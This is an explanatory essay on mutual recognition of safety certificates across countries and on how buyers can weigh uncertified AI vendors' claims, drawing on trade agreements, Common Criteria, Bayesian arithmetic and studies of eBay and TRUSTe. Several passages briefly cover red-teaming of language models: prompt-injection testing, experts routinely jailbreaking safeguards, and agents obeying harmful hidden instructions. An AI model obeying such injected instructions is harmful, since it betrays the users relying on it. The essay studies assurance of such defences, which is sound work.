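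Under the agreement's provisions on electrical safety, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was supposed to rely on European authorities for site visits to European laboratories. But OSHA received applications from laboratories in 15 countries, mostly in languages other than English, and thought the EU had barely reviewed them. It rejected several and insisted on making its own visits, and it started charging for them in 2000. The European Commission considered this a violation of the agreement. The text supports the Commission, but OSHA would have been accountable to American workers if a badly tested product had electrocuted someone.

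Europe lets manufacturers of many electrical products declare their own compliance. In 2008 the European Commission went further than its earlier request and formally proposed that OSHA accept such declarations in place of tests by approved laboratories. It complained that American exporters could enter the European market much more easily than European exporters could enter the American one.

OSHA explained its refusal to accept self-declaration in the Federal Register's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). Nobody had data comparing the safety of independently tested and self-declared products. In 2005, equipment-related electrical injuries at work were nearly twice as common in the EU (0.87 per 100,000 workers) as in the US (0.46). OSHA admitted that the two figures used different definitions and didn't measure injuries from noncompliant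 products, so they are weak evidence that European products were more dangerous. But OSHA needed evidence that self-declaration was safe, and the European Commission couldn't supply it. Governments that want to treat two sets of AI rules as equivalent would have the same problem, because nobody has comparable data on how often certified and uncertified models fail.

US and European medical device regulators tried to build trust by working together. According to FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), neither side was ready to approve any assessor after three years, so they extended the trial by two years. In the next 12 months, the FDA and European assessors carried out six joint audits. At that rate, they would have needed many years to learn how each assessor worked.

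The drug manufacturing rules eventually succeeded because the FDA assessed the inspectors in each EU country, as it had wanted to do from the start. By July 2019 it had recognized those of all 28 countries. This suggests that the mistake in the original agreement was to promise recognition before the regulators had enough staff and evidence to justify it.

The Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2004, when it decided not to pursue more agreements between countries with different rules. It preferred agreements in which both sides had aligned their rules first. A separate EU-US agreement on marine equipment that year was relatively easy to conclude because both sides already followed International Maritime Organization rules.

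Countries therefore tend to accept each other's certificates most easily for products where this is least needed. If a product is simple enough for regulators to trust foreign tests, they may also trust the manufacturer's own declaration, which makes assessors unnecessary. This happened to some extent in telecoms. Claims that a model resists manipulation are more like claims about medical devices, since regulators disagree about the risks and have no shared test.

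### Why more trade doesn't mean better certificates

Accreditors have had more success than governments in accepting each other's work. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run an arrangement in which accreditors examined each other, and those that passed agreed to treat one another's certificates as equivalent. Sixteen accreditors signed in 1998, and 78 had signed by April 2017.

In *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade*, Blind, Mangelsdorf and Pohlisch (2018) studied how such cooperation affected exports between 1999 and 2012. They looked at certificates for ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards. Like ISO/IEC 42001, these standards apply to a company's procedures and not directly to its products. They compared trade between the same pairs of countries over time, allowing for changes in factors such as income, population and trade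 agreements.

Countries with more certificates exported more, and the effect was larger if their accreditor had signed the arrangement. Among developing countries, 10% more certificates per person meant about 2.5% more exports if neither country's accreditor had signed, and about 5% more if only the exporter's had. The extra gain was smaller when both had signed and certificates were common.

The arrangement had no detectable additional effect on trade between developed countries, or on exports from developing countries to developed ones. Blind and colleagues suggest that companies in rich countries have other ways to check their suppliers. In an earlier study of food, drink and tobacco, Blind, Mangelsdorf and Wilson found that recognition especially helped exports to high-income countries. The benefit may therefore depend on the product, and neither study gives a strong reason to expect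 much more trade in AI between the US and Europe.

The larger limitation is that exports depend on buyers' beliefs about certificates, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose an accreditor joins the arrangement and buyers abroad start trusting every assessor it has approved. Exports would rise even if one of those assessors never visited a factory. They might rise more than with strict assessors, because lax certificates are cheaper and easier to get.

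Blind and colleagues cite a case in which buyers were less trusting. Multinational companies kept monitoring the quality of surgical instruments from certified Pakistani manufacturers, partly because nobody effectively supervised the local certifiers. The researchers expect membership in the arrangement to reduce this monitoring. That would save money, but it would be safe only if the peer reviews made the certifiers more accurate, which the study didn't measure. To find out, someone would have to repeat a random sample of audits in several countries before and after their accreditors joined.

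### Why the Common Criteria countries cut back

Each Common Criteria certificate for IT security has an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which indicates how thoroughly evaluators examined the product. Under an arrangement from 2000, member countries accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4, but they later decided that this limit was too high.

Since a new arrangement took effect in September 2014, members generally have to accept certificates only up to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority. They have to accept higher levels only if the evaluation strictly follows a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that several countries have agreed for one type of product, such as firewalls.

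Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) gave the official reason, that shared profiles would help evaluators produce "repeatable, comparable" results. All the members supported the profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) took a harsher view of the same plan, concluding that the scheme had failed to set a common and sufficiently high standard and that some countries apparently no longer trusted others' certificates at the higher levels. atsec evaluates products under the scheme, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the author was inferring the countries' motives. But the two explanations fit together, because a country has little reason to trust a foreign evaluation that its own evaluators couldn't reproduce.

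The same solution would work less well for language models. A shared script for testing prompt injection would give similar results in Paris and Tokyo, but it would probably rely on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed that such lists are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Letting assessors invent their own attacks makes the test more realistic but harder for another country to reproduce.

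Countries could compromise by standardizing the attacker's effort and leaving testers free to choose their methods. They would still need to check that testers using the same amount of effort were equally good at finding weaknesses.

### Shopping for the laxest assessor

Recognition also affects which assessor a vendor chooses. Suppose several countries recognize ten assessors. Nine of them wrongly pass 5% of the false claims they assess, and the tenth passes 40%. If the countries assign assessors at random, the overall rate of false passes is:

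(9 × 5% + 1 × 40%) / 10 = 8.5%

If applicants can choose their assessor, and all those with false claims go to the tenth, the rate is 40%. An official who looked only at the assessors' average error rate would still see 8.5%, because the assessors themselves haven't changed.

If 200 of 1,000 claims are false and true claims always pass, random assignment produces 17 false certificates, about 2% of all certificates issued. If vendors with false claims all choose the tenth assessor while vendors with true claims spread evenly across all ten, the number of false certificates rises to 80, about 9% of the total. The tenth assessor issues all 80, along with 80 true ones, so half of its certificates are false. A buyer who knew this could ignore that assessor, but under the agreement buyers are meant to treat all ten alike.

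Vendors can shop for a lenient assessor without knowing precise error rates, because they only need to hear that one assessor asks fewer questions. The EU's ban on competing accreditors doesn't prevent this, since a manufacturer can usually hire a notified body from another member state. PIP, a French breast implant manufacturer, hired a German one, although nothing indicates that it was looking for a lenient assessor.

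Vendors can also apply to one assessor after another until one approves their claim. If the ten assessors' mistakes are independent, a false claim submitted to all of them has a 62% chance of passing at least once. Replacing the tenth assessor with another strict one would lower this only to 40%, so removing lax assessors is not enough. Assessors also have to share their refusals, so that each knows what earlier ones found.

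Peer review must therefore limit the error rate of the worst assessor, not just the average. Reviewers who only check whether an accreditor has suitable procedures are unlikely to find the one bad assessor among ten. Testing assessors with planted flaws would work better. For example, reviewers could give each assessor 20 false claims and investigate any assessor that approved four or more. An assessor with a 40% error rate would avoid investigation only 1.6% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate would be investigated unnecessarily about as rarely.

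The reviewers then need the power to act. The 1998 agreement let each side suspend individual assessors, so a country could reject one laboratory without abandoning the whole agreement. For AI, other countries would have to learn of a suspension within hours, since a vendor can sell an agent abroad as soon as it has a certificate. Publishing each assessor's results would make it harder for accreditors to be lenient with each other.

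### What AI assessors can use abroad

Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets assessors from outside the EU do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country. They must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or offer an equivalent level of compliance. The EU's 1998 mutual recognition agreement with the United States doesn't give American assessors this right, because AI is not one of the six sectors it covers.

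A new agreement would give American assessors little work. Providers assess themselves in seven of the eight areas of high-risk use, as Jacobs and colleagues explain, so there are no European certificates to issue in those areas. Article 39 would matter mainly for biometrics and for AI in products such as medical devices.

Subcontracting is a simpler option. The AI Act lets a notified body hire another firm for specific tasks, if the provider agrees and the firm meets the same requirements. An American laboratory could attack the model while the European notified body remained responsible for the certificate. Exporters often preferred subcontracting to the 1998 agreement because they could keep working with assessors who already knew their products. Its safety depends on how well the notified body can judge the laboratory's work.

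For voluntary certificates, accreditors already recognize one another. IAF, whose members accredited certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), whose members accredited laboratories, voted in 2019 to merge. ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* says the resulting non-profit was established in 2024 and planned to be fully operational in 2026. The new organization has since taken over the two older arrangements, and a single agreement will cover everything they did (IAF, 2026). A single agreement could suit AI, where a certifier often needs a laboratory's test results, but the merger doesn't give accreditors any new expertise in attacking models.

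The arrangement is most useful for ISO/IEC 42001. If a British certifier is accredited for AI management systems, and its accreditor has international recognition for that work, accreditors in other member countries should treat the certificate as equivalent to their own. UKAS, the British accreditor, describes this as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". But an audit of a company's procedures isn't evidence that a model resists attack, even if other countries recognize the certificate, and the certificate doesn't replace an assessment that the AI Act requires. AIUC-1 certificates don't have this international recognition, because AIUC approves the auditors itself.

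California's SB 813 allows something similar without a treaty. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the state's Government Operations Agency must reduce duplicate work where practicable. It can do this by accepting reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements", provided they also satisfy California's own. Because this acceptance is one-sided, California can reject a weak report without breaking an agreement with another government.

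It is less clear which reports will count. The clause appears in the section on how the agency designates verifiers, so a foreign accreditor's review of an audit firm might help that firm qualify in California. The law doesn't clearly allow a foreign audit of a model to replace a Californian one.

Some government institutes have tested the same models together. In November 2024 an international network of these institutes announced its first joint exercise, in which American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The American and British institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year, before its release. Neither institute issues certificates, so these tests don't commit one country to accept the other's conclusions.

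Before countries agree to recognize each other's certificates, they need to know how much a result depends on who ran the test. Joint tests can show this. If two institutes attack the same saved copy of a model with the same budget and report failure rates of 2% and 8%, neither country should automatically accept the other's certificates for resistance to manipulation. They could accept some claims about a model's identity sooner, because a hash of the model's weights is the same in every country and a foreign assessor can check it without trusting anyone's skill at breaking models.

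## How far to discount a claim that nobody has certified

Most buyers have only a vendor's uncertified statement and need to decide how much to discount it. The discount can be close to zero or very large, depending mainly on whether the vendor could have obtained a certificate and how strict the assessor would have been.

### Why silence can count against a vendor

The economist George Akerlof described the basic problem in a 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose half the AI agents on the market are reliable and worth $100,000 a year to a buyer, while the other half are unreliable and worth $20,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60,000. If a reliable agent costs $70,000 a year to provide, its vendor loses money and leaves the market. Buyers then realize that only unreliable agents remain, and the price falls to $20,000.

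In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out what happens if sellers can prove their quality for free. Suppose five vendors have agents with failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Buyers who know nothing more will assume the average, 3%, so the two best vendors gain by publishing proof. The average among the silent vendors is then 4%, which gives the vendor at 3% a reason to publish. That raises the average to 4.5%, so the vendor at 4% publishes too. Only the worst vendor stays silent, so buyers can assume that a silent vendor's failure rate is 5%. Economists call this "unraveling".

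*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews why sellers often don't disclose their quality voluntarily. One reason is cost. Suppose a certificate costs $300,000, the low end of what Brundage and colleagues expect for their most limited audit, and lets a vendor earn $1,000 more from each customer. A vendor with fewer than 300 customers would lose money on it, however good its agent was.

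Unraveling also stops if some vendors have no proof to offer, perhaps because they don't know their own failure rate or can't find a competent assessor. Vendors with bad results can then hide among those with no results. *Test Design* gives the example of a job candidate who doesn't mention submitting a paper to a journal. Employers can't tell whether the journal rejected a paper, hasn't replied or never received one. An AI vendor that fails an assessment can likewise hide the failure by staying silent, unless the assessor publishes its refusals.

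How far to discount an uncertified claim also depends on who decides whether to seek a certificate. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that a missing certificate suggests the seller has something to hide when the seller makes that decision, but is no evidence about the product when the buyer does. A hospital that could have commissioned a test but didn't has no reason to hold the missing result against the vendor.

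### Certifiers that profit from revealing little

Even a certificate may contain little information. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyzes a monopoly certifier that learns each seller's quality and decides what to reveal. In a class of markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

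*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) shows how a certifier can make money without testing anything. In its numerical example, each seller has a chance *θ* of having a high-quality product, and all values of *θ* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A seller can earn *θ*² from a buyer who believes the chance is *θ*.

1. The certifier offers a meaningless certificate for 1/4.
2. Buyers assume the worst about any seller without one, so an uncertified seller earns nothing.
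3. Practically every seller therefore buys the certificate.
4. Buyers learn only that a certified seller has an average chance of 1/2, so each seller earns (1/2)² = 1/4, all of which goes to the certifier.

The certificate is valuable only because buyers penalize sellers that lack one. Buyers of AI who heavily discount every uncertified claim could therefore create a market for worthless certificates.

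Celik and Strausz's main result concerns sellers that only partly know their own quality, much as a developer only partly knows how its model will withstand attack. A monopoly certifier can get these sellers to reveal what they know by offering certificates at different prices, but it holds back new test results even when testing costs it nothing. If it offered an informative test cheaply to sellers with doubtful products, sellers with better products would choose that test too, and the certifier would earn less from them. In the paper's numerical example, the expected gains from trade are 1/4 without certification, 1/3 with the most profitable certificates and 1/2 if tests reveal everything.

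Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. That result may not carry over to AI, because competition made New York's emissions testers more lenient.

Some labels reveal much more than others. *Coarse Grades* compares two American labels for household appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. A simple pass can make sense, because a vendor with a mediocre result might apply for a pass but not for a published score. But a pass at a 2% threshold looks the same whether the agent's failure rate is 0.1% or 1.9%.

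### The discount by Bayes' rule

A buyer can calculate the discount with Bayes' rule after estimating a few quantities. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a share *c* of vendors have access to certification, regardless of whether their claims are true. Suppose also that every vendor with access applies, and that assessors pass 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

Imagine 2,000 vendors, 1,000 with true claims and 1,000 with false ones. If *c* is 5%, 50 vendors from each group apply. Assessors pass 45 of the true claims and 15 of the false ones, so a certified claim has a 45/60, or 75%, chance of being true. That leaves 955 true claims and 985 false ones without a certificate. An uncertified claim is therefore 49% likely to be true, only one point below the 50% chance before the buyer considered certification.

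If *c* is 95%, 950 vendors from each group apply. Assessors pass 855 true claims and 285 false ones, so a certified claim is still 75% likely to be true. But only 145 true claims remain uncertified, compared with 715 false ones, and an uncertified claim is just 17% likely to be true. In general:

P(true | uncertified) = (1 − 0.9*c*) / [(1 − 0.9*c*) + (1 − 0.3*c*)]

Suppose the assessors become lax and pass 80% of false claims. With *c* at 95%, they certify 855 true claims and 760 false ones, leaving 145 true and 240 false claims uncertified.

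| | Rare certification (*c* = 5%) | Common certification (*c* = 95%) | Common but lax certification (*c* = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false claims that pass | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that a certified claim is true | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Chance that an uncertified claim is true | 49% | 17% | 38% |

A missing certificate is weak evidence against a claim if certificates are scarce or easy to get. If they are easy to get, having one is also less reassuring. Scarcity alone doesn't make the existing certificates less reliable.

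The 17% figure combines two groups. Of the 860 uncertified vendors, 100 never had access, and half of their claims are true. Assessors refused the other 760, and only 12.5% of those claims are true. A buyer who can find out which group a vendor belongs to should use that group's rate instead of 17%.

### How buyers discount in practice

Baseball cards are a good test of how people treat uncertified claims because independent graders will examine a card for $6 to $20 and seal it in a case with its grade. In *Price, Quality and Reputation*, Jin and Kato (2005) tracked 1,124 eBay auctions of five well-known cards over about seven months in 2001. Two-thirds of the auctions were for graded cards, and the sellers of the rest could claim any quality they liked.

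Buyers discounted these claims heavily. In May 2001, copies of one card certified as a 10, the highest grade, sold for an average of $1,450, while ungraded copies whose sellers claimed a 10 averaged $94. A discount of more than 90% makes sense when grading is cheap and common, because the owner of a perfect card could easily have had it certified.

But the discount was still too small. After allowing for differences such as the card and the seller's rating, ungraded cards with a claimed grade of 9 sold for 33% more than those claimed to be below 9, and cards with a claimed 10 sold for 51% more. To see what the extra money bought, Jin and Kato bought 107 ungraded cards and had them professionally graded. About half came from sellers who made the boldest claims, and the rest came from sellers who made moderate claims or none.

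Authentic cards from the two groups were almost equally good, with average grades of 7.30 for the bold claims and 7.37 for the others. However, 11 cards were counterfeit or never arrived, and 9 of those came from sellers with bold claims. Bold claims were therefore evidence of a higher risk of fraud, but some buyers paid extra for them. Jin and Kato think these buyers were most likely naive about what the claims meant. They consider other explanations, such as a taste for gambling, but find them less convincing.

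Buyers of stamps applied a smaller discount. Dewan and Hsu (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Electronic Markets*, compared eBay prices with those for matched stamps at a specialist auction site where buyers had little reason to doubt quality. The eBay prices were 10–15% lower, and the gap was wider for more valuable stamps. This fits the theory, because buyers have more to lose if an expensive stamp is bad. But the two sites may have differed in other ways, so doubt about quality might not explain the whole gap.

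*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) isolates how people react to silence, which neither study of online auctions does. In its laboratory game, one player had private information and could either reveal it to a second player, the receiver, or withhold it. The researchers also asked both players what they believed. Informed players tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news, because they correctly expected receivers not to be suspicious enough. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting of silence.

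A buyer of AI agents may make the same mistake, since feedback is often slow. If no attacker has targeted the agent, the buyer may not learn for years whether the vendor's claim was true. But the lesson applies only to vendors that had something to reveal. The informed player in the laboratory game always had information to disclose, whereas many AI vendors have never had an assessment.

### When the certified websites were worse

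The Bayesian calculation assumes that vendors with true and false claims are equally likely to apply. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes a case where that assumption seems far from true. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman compared TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated tests on websites for junk mail, unwanted programs and other problems.

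| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Sites without one | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

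Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. An untrustworthy site has a lot to gain from a seal, because some visitors would otherwise leave. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, so such a site could usually get a seal. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. Naive visitors, or those who remembered the reputable companies that joined first, could keep the seal valuable long after it stopped being informative.

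TRUSTe's membership did get worse over time. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites on its list in January 2006. (Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behavior.)

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. This suggests the process was more than a formality, but not that the rejected 12% were the untrustworthy ones. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover everything SiteAdvisor tested, such as the volume of email a site sent. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that visitors treated the seal as a general sign of good practice.

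A competing seal from BBBOnLine involved more checking, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy. That is too few to show that the seal worked, and the difference from other sites wasn't statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate suggested that certified sites were less trustworthy than others. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applications and later closed the program to new applicants.

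A certificate counts in a vendor's favor only if vendors with true claims are more likely to hold one than vendors with false claims. This depends on how often each group applies and how often it passes. If assessors pass 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the certificate counts in the vendor's favor as long as vendors with false claims are less than three times as likely to apply. If assessors pass 80% of false claims, that limit falls to 1.125 times. Suppose half of all claims are true, and 40% of vendors with true claims and 50% of those with false ones apply to these laxer assessors. A certified claim is then 47% likely to be true and an uncertified one 52%, so a buyer should prefer the vendor without the certificate.

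### Applying the method to one AI vendor

The earlier sample claim was that version 3.1 of an invented agent can withstand an expert with $1,000 of computing for 40 hours. Before considering certificates, a buyer should ask how often claims like this are true. UK AISI's experts needed about six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and they have always broken the safeguards they tested. Those tests concerned different kinds of misuse, so they aren't an exact guide, but a starting estimate of 50% would be generous. Suppose the buyer chooses 20%.

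A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. A certificate from the stricter assessors triples those odds, because true claims are three times as likely to pass as false ones (90% compared with 30%). The other rows use the same method.

| What the buyer knows about the certificate | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| None, and 5% of vendors have access to the stricter assessors | 20% |
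| None, and 95% of vendors have access to the stricter assessors | 5% |
| A stricter assessor refused it | 3% |
| A stricter assessor granted it | 43% |
| A lax assessor granted it | 22% |

Even with a certificate from a strict assessor, the claim is more likely false than true, because the starting estimate was so low. A more modest claim, such as withstanding a layperson for one hour, might deserve more confidence without a certificate than this claim does with a certificate.

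The second row is closest to the current situation. Hardly any vendor can get a claim about expert effort certified yet, so the lack of a certificate isn't suspicious. The buyer still has good reason to doubt the claim, almost entirely because experts have broken other systems.

Buyers can improve on these estimates by asking the vendor whether any assessor offers a certificate for this claim and whether any has refused to give the vendor one. A false answer in a signed contract could give the buyer grounds to sue.

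### Evidence other than a certificate

Buyers can weigh other evidence as they weigh a certificate, by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose 60% of vendors with true claims would publish their full test methods and results, but only 20% of those with false claims would. Publication would then triple the odds that the claim is true, as a certificate from the stricter assessors does.

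The publication deserves that much weight only if it includes details that could embarrass the vendor, such as the attacks used, the attacker's budget, the number of configurations tested and the results of adaptive attacks. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is a good example because it includes the stronger attacker's successes along with the flattering 1.0%.

An open bounty can be even better evidence. Suppose the vendor of version 3.1 offers a reward to anyone who breaks the agent within the effort limits in its claim, and nobody wins in three months. If the bounty had a 70% chance of exposing a false claim, the lack of a winner multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which raises the probability from 20% to about 45%. But if the reward was so small that the bounty had only a 10% chance of exposing a false claim, the probability rises to just 22%. Vendors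 should therefore publish how many people tried and for how long.

Akerlof suggested guarantees as a remedy when buyers can't judge quality, and a warranty could serve the same purpose for AI. Suppose a vendor makes a profit of $1 million a year from 200 customers and promises $50,000 to each one whose agent obeys a harmful hidden instruction. If the vendor's stability claim is true and 2 customers collect each year, the warranty costs $100,000. If the claim is false and 30 collect, it costs $1.5 million, which is more than the profit. A vendor whose claim is false therefore has good reason not to offer the warranty, unless it doesn't know its own failure rate or expects to go bankrupt before customers collect.

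A warranty's exclusions matter as much as the advertised amount. When Jin and Kato ran their study, eBay reimbursed buyers up to $200, minus a $25 fee, if an item never arrived, but didn't guarantee the quality of items that did. TRUSTe's terms went further and prohibited visitors from relying on its certifications, according to Edelman. An AI warranty that excludes "novel attacks" could be similarly worthless.

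Insurance is useful evidence if the insurer examined this particular agent and would lose money if it failed. In that case, a lower premium than those for similar agents suggests that the insurer is confident in this one. A general business policy that happens to cover AI is much weaker evidence, because the insurer may never have tested the agent.

Incident history takes less effort to check but is easier to misread. A good history has some value to buyers on eBay. For *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual identity and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots sold under the established identity.

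However, reputation may be evidence of the wrong quality. In the baseball card study, sellers with better ratings were less likely to commit fraud, but the authentic cards they sent were no better. Customer reviews of an AI vendor could similarly reflect quick support and reliable service but not resistance to attack. Sellers can also abandon a bad history. One eBay seller completed seven sales to earn good feedback, then committed fraud in 25 of the next 27 auctions and dropped the account. An AI vendor can start afresh more legitimately by releasing a new version, so buyers should ask about incidents across all versions and in how many sessions attackers had a chance to succeed.

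Buyers shouldn't multiply the odds separately for each piece of evidence when several pieces rest on the same test. For example, if an insurer set its premium after reading the vendor's published results, the policy adds little evidence beyond those results.

### What a blanket discount costs small developers

A buyer who applies the same discount to every uncertified claim will trust large vendors too much and small vendors too little. Suppose half of the vendors are large, with 95% access to certification, and half are small, with 5% access. With the original pass rates, an uncertified claim is 17% likely to be true if it comes from a large vendor and 49% likely if it comes from a small one. A buyer who ignores vendor size would assign both claims the average across all uncertified claims, which is 39%.

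The unfair discount could drive good small developers out of business, much as low prices drove out reliable vendors in Akerlof's argument. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show in a general model of certification that the market for uncertified products can collapse and leave society considerably worse off, mostly because of the effect on the market rather than the direct cost of certification.

Making certificates easier to get would help small developers only if the assessors remained strict. A certificate that is harder to get may even help newcomers in some markets. *Certification, Reputation, and Entry*, by Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, found that more new sellers entered after eBay made its quality badge more selective. One possible reason is that when fewer established sellers have a badge, buyers have less reason to be suspicious of sellers without one. AI buyers have more to lose from a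 bad choice than most eBay buyers, so the effect may not hold for AI.

Buyers can avoid much of the unfairness by adjusting the discount to what each vendor could reasonably have done. A small developer may not be able to afford a $300,000 audit, but it can publish its test methods and give customers a saved copy of the agent to attack. Declining to take these cheaper steps is more suspicious than lacking a certificate.

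A large buyer could also offer to pay for the assessment. If the vendor still refused without a good reason, such as protecting other customers' data, the buyer would be right to discount the claim much more. Stahl and Strausz warn that a certifier paid by buyers has an incentive to obstruct market transparency, so the buyer should insist on the right to share the results.
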